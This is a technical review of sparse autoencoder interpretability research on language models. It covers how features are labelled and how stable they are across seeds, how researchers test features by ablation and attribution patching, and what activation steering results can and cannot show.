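Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They recorded the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. About 2% of the features in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. Later methods reduced this share by training dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Shi and colleagues report that one such method left 7% of features dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4.

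Training produces only numbered directions, so to find out what a feature responds to, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature is strongest. For feature 31164353 in the largest Sonnet dictionary, nearly all of these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. At lower strengths, the feature is also active for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so a label based only on the top passages would be too narrow.

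Millions of features are too many for people to label by reading each one's top passages, so a language model writes the labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of a feature's top passages and writes a short description as the label. A separate GPT-4o-mini then receives the label and 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

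A label of this kind summarises when a feature is active but doesn't describe its effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a feature with a clear label may have a weak or unexpected effect. A feature with a good label may also be inactive in some text where the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations of four selected features almost always matched their labels, but they had difficulty measuring how often a feature missed text that its label described.

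Researchers can also label a feature by comparing its direction with the model's output vocabulary and listing the tokens whose logits it would raise most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) shows a feature that is active in a passage about cooking starch and whose top tokens include "food" and "products". This list covers only the feature's direct effect on the logits.

### What each kind of dictionary reads and rebuilds

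| Dictionary | Reads | Rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | The residual stream at one layer | The same activation |
| Attention-output SAE | The output of one attention layer | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to one MLP layer | That MLP layer's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | Activations at one or more layers | Activations at several layers |

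The features an SAE finds in the residual stream may come from any earlier layer, while those it finds in an attention layer's output come from that layer's heads. Neither SAE shows how an MLP layer turns one feature into another. A transcoder makes this easier to trace because it replaces the MLP's computation with a sparse approximation.

A transcoder feature i with strength zᵢ and direction Dᵢ directly contributes zᵢ(Dᵢ · uⱼ) to a feature j in a later transcoder, where uⱼ holds the encoder weights of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt, so researchers can compute Dᵢ · uⱼ once from the weights. Shi and colleagues point out that the result describes the transcoder and applies to the model only as far as the two agree. This calculation also treats the attention patterns as fixed, as does the circuit tracing of Ameisen and colleagues, which uses cross-layer transcoders.

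The evidence on how well transcoders approximate a model is mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, one comparison on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models found transcoders as good as SAEs or better. Gemma Scope, which introduced an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders worse than SAEs in all six layers it compared.

Separate SAEs may each relearn the same feature at every layer where it persists. Crosscoders address this duplication. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But at large scale, it needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

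### Reconstruction error

The three Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest, up to 35%, was reconstruction error, which the features don't capture. When researchers edit a feature, they often calculate the error e = x − x̂ first and add it back after the edit, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, to keep the parts of the activation that the SAE missed.

The reconstruction error can contain information that the model needs. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which circuits of about 100 features explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. The circuits also included this error as extra components, and removing those from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

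A high share of explained variance can also mislead, because directions that vary a lot don't always matter to the output. In another study in the survey, an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used only two. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs, after the first token, hardly changed the output.

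### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides a general feature into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. One transcoder that Shi and colleagues discuss had a separate feature for each sum in simple addition. Feature splitting makes it hard to count a model's features. In a comparison on a four-layer language model, the number of live transcoder features rose with dictionary size. A method that decomposes the weights found about 6,500 to 7,000 live components across an eightfold range of sizes. Gemma Scope's developers likewise warn that 30 million dictionary entries would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

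Absorption is harder to notice from a feature's label. Suppose one feature is active for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". The sparsity penalty favours using one feature instead of two, so the "snake" feature may also come to encode the first letter, leaving the S feature inactive on "snake". Every passage that activates the S feature still fits its label, but when the feature is inactive, the word may still begin with S.

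Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, so the general features there can't omit cases that narrower features later in the dictionary would cover. On Gemma-2-2B, this lowered a measure of first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The benefit may not be general, because Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types on board-game models whose true features were known.

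### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, and a different random seed can lead to different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Of the 16,384 features in an SAE, 52.2% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%.

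Feature stability depended heavily on the type of SAE. With a similar number of active features, the older ReLU design had 81.0% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK. Training the TopK SAEs for longer helped at first, but about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loss may stop improving long before its features stabilize. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic and found that the loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while dictionaries trained from different seeds kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000 epochs.

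Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less individually than stable ones. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less, even when four times as many were removed. Many of them respond to word fragments or punctuation. Together, however, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space. One explanation is that the SAEs learn different directions within the same plane. In an artificial dataset where some true features lay in a shared plane, those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

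These figures are based on direction alone. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that how similar two features are in direction and how similar they are in when they activate can vary independently, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. A matching direction is therefore not enough to justify applying a feature's label from one SAE to a feature in another.

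### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE with good scores has found real features. They first made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

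They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions never changed. In the soft-frozen version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stayed random, and the SAE learned only its thresholds and decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

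| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The average label score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

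According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs, but this comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE in every column. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible alignment with a target to about 0.31. Editing still scored 0.681 and probing 0.637 under that stricter limit, so the main criticism, that an SAE can score well on these measures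 with mostly random directions, still holds.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs themselves. Chanin (2026) audited the same benchmark suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and also found serious faults. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a test of removing spurious correlations. Chanin found that an expanded version of probing, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable measure, though it still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

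Other work has looked for tests that random SAEs fail. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared the effect of removing a feature from an image model with that of removing its closest match in an SAE from another seed. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, but for none when the second SAE had random directions. This is unsurprising because a random direction rarely points close to a learned one.

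A different control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs for untrained Pythia models had label and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high label scores for an untrained GPT-2, but a much smaller share of its features was stable across seeds. Stability therefore differed between trained and untrained models even when label scores were high for both, although a feature can reappear in every run without the model using it.

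## Testing what a feature does by removing it

A feature can reappear in every SAE, have an accurate label and be active whenever a model behaves in a certain way, yet contribute nothing to that behaviour. If two features are always active together but later layers use only one, researchers cannot identify which one from activations alone. They would have to remove each feature separately and check which removal changes the output.

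### Information that the model doesn't use

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, fitted to predict some property. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the property, but later layers may not use that information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements and recorded its activation just before it wrote "True" or "False". They then ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the logit difference between "True" and "False" responded to a small change in the feature's strength. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

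Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own output, which shifted by 24% when they were removed and by 5% when the shared features were removed. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers were not a sign that it had stopped working.

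The contrast is weaker when features are ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. Some of the shared features' advantage also comes from how they were selected, because a high rank on the second list means that small changes to the feature already move the answer. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest, since 86 of the 90 answers that changed among 800 statements went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

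### The edit

An SAE splits an activation x into a constant, the contributions of its features and the reconstruction error e:

x = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

To give one feature a new strength α, an experimenter replaces its contribution zd with αd and leaves every other term alone. The edited activation is

x′ = x + (α − z)d

Setting a feature's strength α to zero removes the feature. Setting α to the feature's average strength is called mean ablation, and holding it at a chosen value, often a high one, is called clamping. For example, if the activation is (4, 0.5) and the feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 4, removing the feature leaves (0, 0.5) and clamping it to 10 gives (10, 0.5). Both edits leave the 0.5 unchanged because it is reconstruction error in this example.

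Replacing a feature's activation z with α = 0 changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive, because z is already zero there. Mean ablation and clamping to a nonzero value do change those tokens, because they add αd, where d is the feature's decoder direction.

Ablating a feature subtracts only the strength the encoder assigned it, which may be less than the activation's full component along the feature's direction. For example, suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) and a JumpReLU encoder sets its strength to zero when the activation's component along that direction is below 3. The feature then has zero strength in the activation (2, 0.5), so ablating it changes nothing, even though the activation has a component of 2 along that direction that later layers may use.

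### Choosing the baseline

The effect of an edit is a difference between two runs, so it depends on the run without the edit. Let F(x) be some output that the rest of the model computes from x, such as a logit. Researchers use two comparisons:

- Error kept: F(x + (α − z)d) − F(x)
- Two reconstructions: F(x̂ + (α − z)d) − F(x̂)

Both comparisons make the same edit, but the second leaves out the reconstruction error throughout. The results would agree if F were linear, but they can differ when the model has a threshold. Suppose the model answers "yes" if the activation extends at least 3 units in some direction. The feature contributes 2 units in that direction, other features contribute 1, and the reconstruction error contributes 2.

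| Comparison | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | 5 | 3 | still "yes" |
| Two reconstructions | 3 | 1 | changes |
| Original activation against edited reconstruction | 5 | 1 | changes |

Keeping the error measures the feature's effect in the model as it normally runs. However, the error may contain part of the same concept, which can make up for the missing feature. Comparing two reconstructions avoids this problem but measures the effect in a model that already lacks everything the SAE failed to capture. The last comparison in the table is the one to avoid, because half of the drop comes from deleting the error, not the feature.

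The reconstruction error can easily be larger than the edit. In the experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations. A vector with that similarity differs from the original by at least 45% of the original's length, while ablating the shared features removed only 5.7%. Tiwari and colleagues kept the error, so it didn't contribute to the changes they measured.

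### Attribution patching

Testing every active feature at every position of a prompt can take thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient ∇F, which contains the slope of the output with respect to every number in the activation. The estimated effect of an edit is then

F(x′) − F(x) ≈ (α − z)(d · ∇F)

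After the backward pass, each estimate takes only a dot product. If a feature is active at several positions, the researcher adds up its estimates.

This first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the edit. If F(x) = x²/4 and x is 2, the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of reducing x to zero is −2. The real effect is −1, because the curve flattens as x falls. Saturation can instead cause an underestimate. If a neuron is already at its maximum, the slope is zero and so is the estimate, even if removing a strong enough feature would switch the neuron off.

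### From discovery scores to effects

Researchers usually choose features by how their activations vary with a behaviour and only then intervene on them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that this variation does not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention.

Suppose two prompts produce activations (x₁, x₂) of (0, 0) and (1, 0), and outputs of 0 and 1. The rest of the model might compute F = x₁ or F = x₁ + 5x₂. Both functions fit the observations because x₂ was zero each time. But adding 1 to x₂ has no effect under the first function and raises the output by 5 under the second. Any correlation, probe coefficient or statistical test that uses only these activations and outputs will give the same result in both cases.

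The general result is that the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign if two main conditions hold. First, the average edit must move the activation in a direction that is not a linear combination of the differences between observed activations. Second, the candidate functions must be smooth, and adding a linear function to any candidate must give another candidate. Someone could avoid this conclusion if they had good reason to rule out most of these functions, or if they had the model's weights and could calculate the gradient.

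The first condition held in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where about 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the range of the observed differences. This figure is weak evidence about language models in general, because they compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The differences among eleven prompts' activations span at most ten dimensions, while the activations had hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each position. The condition might fail with enough varied prompts.

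The probe's prediction can be wrong even with a large sample. Their second result divides the gap between the probe's prediction and the first-order effect into three terms. In the examples below, the probe is a straight line fitted to the output. When the activation has two numbers, the probe uses only the first.

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output F | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
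|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved response (the Stein residual) | −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | two numbers that are always equal | the second number | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit and slope vary together | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | remove x | −½ | −1 |

In the first row, the line through the two observed outputs is less steep than the curve x³ at either point. In the second row, the numbers always rise together, so the slope for the first number includes the effect of the second number, which the edit doesn't change. In the third row, an ablation removes more where the feature is stronger, and the output is also more sensitive there. Multiplying an average edit by a single slope doesn't account for this link between edit size and sensitivity.

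The formula for the gap is exact, but it measures the gap from the first-order effect, which isn't always the real effect. In the third row, removing x lowers the output by ½ on average, exactly as the probe predicts. So when the edit is large, a gradient can't replace running the ablation.

### How the predictions did in practice

Guo and colleagues compared both kinds of prediction with real interventions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. The tasks included recalling capitals, adding numbers and finding the last letter of a word. They removed one feature at a time at every position except the first, kept the reconstruction error, and measured the log-probability of the right answer in standard deviations for the task.

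| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's predicted signs were scored as correct less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing, partly because of the scoring method. The probe used only the final position of the prompt, so it predicted no change when a feature was active only at earlier positions, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Average error is a fairer comparison. The gradient's average error is also lower than the probe's in every model, though in the Gemma models it is only about half as large.

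Probes that averaged a feature over all positions rarely failed to register an edit in this way. They still overstated the effects of ablation, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and had the wrong sign in 16% to 54% of cases. These errors were measured against the first-order effect, not the result of a real ablation.

The gradient predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only at about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. It also became less reliable for larger edits. When the researchers pushed activations along a feature's direction by five times the feature's highest observed strength, the real response per unit differed from the estimate by more than half for most features.

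Guo and colleagues use the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" to illustrate the problem. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features with FDFI, which scores how much each feature helps to predict the output while allowing for correlations between features. Removing the top-ranked of 39 features left the probability almost unchanged, at 0.353. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient had predicted both results closely.

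The increase means that the 23rd feature was lowering the probability of "Turkish" on this prompt. A feature can help to predict an answer without promoting it. But this example illustrates the point and adds little evidence, because the researchers chose it after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the features selected by gradient to have the larger effect. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, removing the same feature raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

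The Italian prompt also shows that the effects of single ablations don't simply add up. Removing the feature alone slightly raised the probability of "Italian", but removing it together with nine others chosen by gradient lowered that probability.

A broader test compared ways of choosing up to ten features to remove together. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was too uncertain to establish which of the two methods is better. The test scored each set by how much removing it changed the answer's log-probability, so it doesn't show which features would be best for a particular purpose, such as correcting an error without causing others.

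### One feature in many contexts

Even when an ablation is accurate, the effect of removing a feature on one prompt may not predict its effect on another. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, by −zd, but later layers combine that change with the rest of the context. In their Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They tested ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12.

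They distinguished two roles for features. A *value-like* feature represents fixed information, such as which country Paris is in. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They looked for value-like features with a task that changes a city's country without changing its other attributes. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks: copying from a sequence, labelling word sets, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words, which also requires knowledge of vocabulary. They counted a feature as pointer-like if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and on a similar share within nearly all of the prompt families.

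The features' frequent activity doesn't show that they contribute to the model's answers, so the researchers removed each task's pointer-like features together. They left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place and used only examples that the model had answered correctly before the removal. As controls, they removed 20 random sets of features of the same size, with similar activation frequency and strength.

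| SAE and task | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Average accuracy, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| TopK, copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| TopK, labelling | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka, labelling | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| Matryoshka, invented rules | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

In all 12 combinations of SAE and task, removing the chosen features had a larger effect than removing random sets did on average. The matched controls make this strong evidence that the chosen sets contribute to the tasks, though not that every feature in them does. The size of the effect also depends on the SAE. Removing five features lowered accuracy on the same copying task by about 4 percentage points with one SAE and 35 with another.

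To study the features one at a time, Hoang and colleagues switched to comparing two reconstructions. Each ablation gave a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. They treated each list as a vector and measured how closely the directions of vectors from different contexts aligned. If a feature always raised and lowered the same logits in the same proportions, all its vectors would point the same way. They also looked for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions or a subspace with a few dimensions.

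Only 3 of 239 pointer-like features had a single shared direction. Another three had effects within a low-dimensional subspace, 74 had diffuse or unresolved effects, and 159 fitted none of the available descriptions. One would expect this of a feature that helps with copying, because it has to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

A shared direction was also rare among value-like features, even though they seem more likely to have a fixed effect. Of those with at least eight usable contexts, it occurred in 5 of 7,715 features in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. The two groups differed mainly in how often they showed a looser, low-dimensional pattern, which was present in 14% to 36% of value-like features, depending on the SAE, but hardly ever in pointer-like ones.

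These figures don't show that nearly every feature has an unpredictable effect on the answer, because the method compares changes across the whole vocabulary. A feature could lower the right answer's logit every time and still fail the test because the other logits changed differently. Many features also fitted no category, which doesn't show that their effects were diffuse. The experiment covers one layer of a small model, but its results are evidence against assuming that a feature's effect on one prompt will recur on others, an assumption that also matters for steering.

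### Matching features that are never active

Sometimes an ablation has no effect because the feature was already inactive. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a toy model that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the compressed activations and matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. A cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a successful match. Bal then presented each known feature alone, removed its match and measured the change in the model's output.

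In a poor SAE, which allowed too many active features, 17 of the 22 matches were never active when the known feature was present. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold were "causally inert", but 77% is the share of all 22 matches, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a repeat with stricter control over random variation, 3 of 18 successful matches were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. Inert matches therefore do occur in this model, but much less often than the 77% figure suggests.

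The inert matches in the good SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. They came from pairs of features that the toy model stored in opposite directions along one line, like the two features in h = f₁ − f₂. The SAE had one feature for the positive side of the line. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so this feature also counted as an almost perfect match for the known feature on the negative side. But the encoder only allows positive strengths, so the SAE feature was never active when the negative one was present, and ablating it then had no effect.

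Adding the same direction with a negative sign still moved the output for the negative feature, by 203 and 310 times the average change in the other outputs. An ablation can therefore have no effect even when the direction influences the output, because z may already have been zero. Researchers can check for this before they intervene by counting how often the feature is active on relevant inputs. Keeping the sign of the cosine would also have ruled out these matches.

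The evidence from a real language model is slight. Bal estimated a direction in GPT-2 small for each of 83 concepts, using eight prompts about the concept and eight other prompts, and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts had a successful match, and one of those matches was inert. The matches were also unspecific, since one SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

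### A different dictionary, a different removal

The result of an ablation also depends on how the SAE divides the activation into features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations lie along a single line, infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly using different features. For example, one dictionary can rebuild the activation (6, 0) from a single feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 6. Another can use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5. Removing the feature in the first dictionary leaves (0, 0). Removing the first feature in the second dictionary leaves (3, −4), which is half the original activation plus a sideways component that it never had. The paper also proves that this sideways error has no upper limit. An ablation can therefore change the output because it creates an unusual activation,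 even if the model never used the feature as a separate unit.

Even a feature with the same direction in another dictionary may be active on different tokens, so removing it can be a different edit. For image models, Li measures the squared difference between the two edits, relative to the size of the first, as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity between their directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions and overall strengths are identical, so c and r are both 1, but ρ is only 0.5. The result is 1, the same as if the second ablation had removed nothing. In Li's experiments, a cut-off on this measure wrongly predicted whether two removals would have similar effects on the model's output for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. Li added this rule after the main comparisons,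 but it also did better than a rule based on directions when tested on a second sample of features.

The way an SAE is trained can also change the side effects of removing its features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one that scores features by cosine similarity. When the researchers removed 500 features, the intended effect on the logits was 21.8 times the unintended effect with the cosine version, but only 1.4 times with the standard one. The intended effects were similar, so nearly all of the difference came from the unintended effects. When they removed only two features, the ratios were much closer, at 8.4 and 5.6.

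The ablation on the Turkish prompt is evidence that one feature of one SAE, at the strength it had on that prompt and with the reconstruction error kept, lowered the probability of "Turkish". A broader claim about how Gemma-2-9B recalls languages would require similar results on many other prompts and with other SAEs.

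## Activation steering and what a changed output proves

In activation steering, an experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and looks at how the text changes. Unlike ablation, steering can test a feature on text where the feature is inactive, and the prompt is often unrelated to the concept. The changes can be striking, but they show the effect of adding the direction, whereas ablation tests whether the feature contributed to the model's original output.

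### The procedure

Steering requires four choices: a layer, a direction w (usually scaled to length 1), a strength α and a set of token positions. At each of these positions, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αw

and lets the later layers run on h′. The model produces a token, the experimenter makes the same addition while the model processes that token, and this continues to the end of the text. Clamping a feature is a close variant in which the size of the addition depends on how active the feature already was.

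In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried steering with features from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while early layers tended to give chaotic text and late ones had little effect. This pattern is an impression from examples and was not measured.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between models because their activation vectors differ in length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they steered. A strength of 10 is therefore substantial relative to the Llama model's activations but negligible relative to Qwen's. Many researchers express strength as a multiple of the highest value they have recorded for the feature. Researchers also steer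 at different token positions. Jørgensen and Hansen steer at every token, including the marker that opens the text, while others steer only at the last token.

### Three sources of directions

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, traces the method to activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to shift a model's output without training anything. A variant from the same year took its directions from the differences between paired positive and negative examples. Three sources of directions are now common:

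- **Difference of means:** the average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it.
- **Probe:** the weights of a linear probe trained to tell the two groups of texts apart.
- **SAE feature:** one row of the decoder matrix W_dec. Finding the direction takes no labelled texts, but someone still has to decide which feature represents the concept.

The difference of means and a probe's direction can differ even when they come from the same texts. Suppose an activation has two numbers. A concept adds s to the first, where s is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and an unrelated property adds n to both. The activation is then (s + n, n). If n has the same average in texts with and without the concept, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly what the concept adds. A probe detects the concept better with the direction (1, −1), because subtracting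 the second number cancels n and leaves s. But that direction can be poor for steering, because adding it to an activation also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept and may matter to later layers.

A weakness of the difference of means is that it includes any other differences between the groups. If n is on average 2 higher in the texts with the concept, the difference becomes (3, 2), and most of it comes from the unrelated property.

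### What a successful steer establishes

In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum. This changed the model's answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge" when it was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street.

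Templeton and colleagues called such results "compelling evidence" that their labels match how the model uses the features. They had based the labels only on texts where the features were active, then tested the labels by turning the features on in prompts where they were inactive. The results could therefore have contradicted the labels. But because the researchers turned the features on, the experiment could not show what the features do when the model activates them itself.

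A successful steer shows that adding a direction, at one layer and one strength, is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested. The model may never use that direction to produce the behaviour in ordinary text. Suppose a later neuron makes the model mention bridges when it receives at least 8 units along a feature's direction. In ordinary text the feature never exceeds 3, and other inputs activate the neuron. Clamping the feature to 30 fills the text with mentions of bridges, but removing it from an ordinary passage about bridges changes nothing.

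A matching ablation, on prompts that produce the behaviour without steering, would expose the problem. One of Templeton and colleagues' experiments comes close. Clamping a feature for code errors to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. When the code had a bug, clamping the feature to a large negative value made the model predict the output the code would have had without the bug. The second test is better evidence about normal use, because the feature is already active on faulty code without steering. It is still not an ablation, since the encoder never assigns a negative strength.

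A failed steer is also ambiguous, because the behaviour may need two features at once, as in an AND gate.

### Testing a label with both signs

If a feature represents the concept in its label, adding its direction should usually add the concept to the text, and subtracting it should remove the concept. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" that passed both tests. At a strength of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it no longer said "coffee" when asked about a Swedish breakfast drink that comes mainly from Brazil.

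Another of their features, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When they steered it at −20 on a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote related words such as "casket". The direction clearly and consistently affected words that begin with "coff", but an experimenter who tried only prompts about drinks could easily have concluded that the label was correct. Two more features, in other layers, had the same label but different effects.

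Some of their other examples are less informative. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6 and 8, by which point the grammar had started to get worse. Ronge and colleagues see this as a sign that steering is fragile. It may be fragile, but they sampled the text with some randomness and show only one continuation for each strength. Almost any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer, and they did not try random directions to check.

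### A range of strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually validate a feature's label at one typical steering strength, and should instead test a single feature, several features together and a random direction at each of several strengths. They tested a Qwen feature whose most strongly activating passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each at every strength.

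| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

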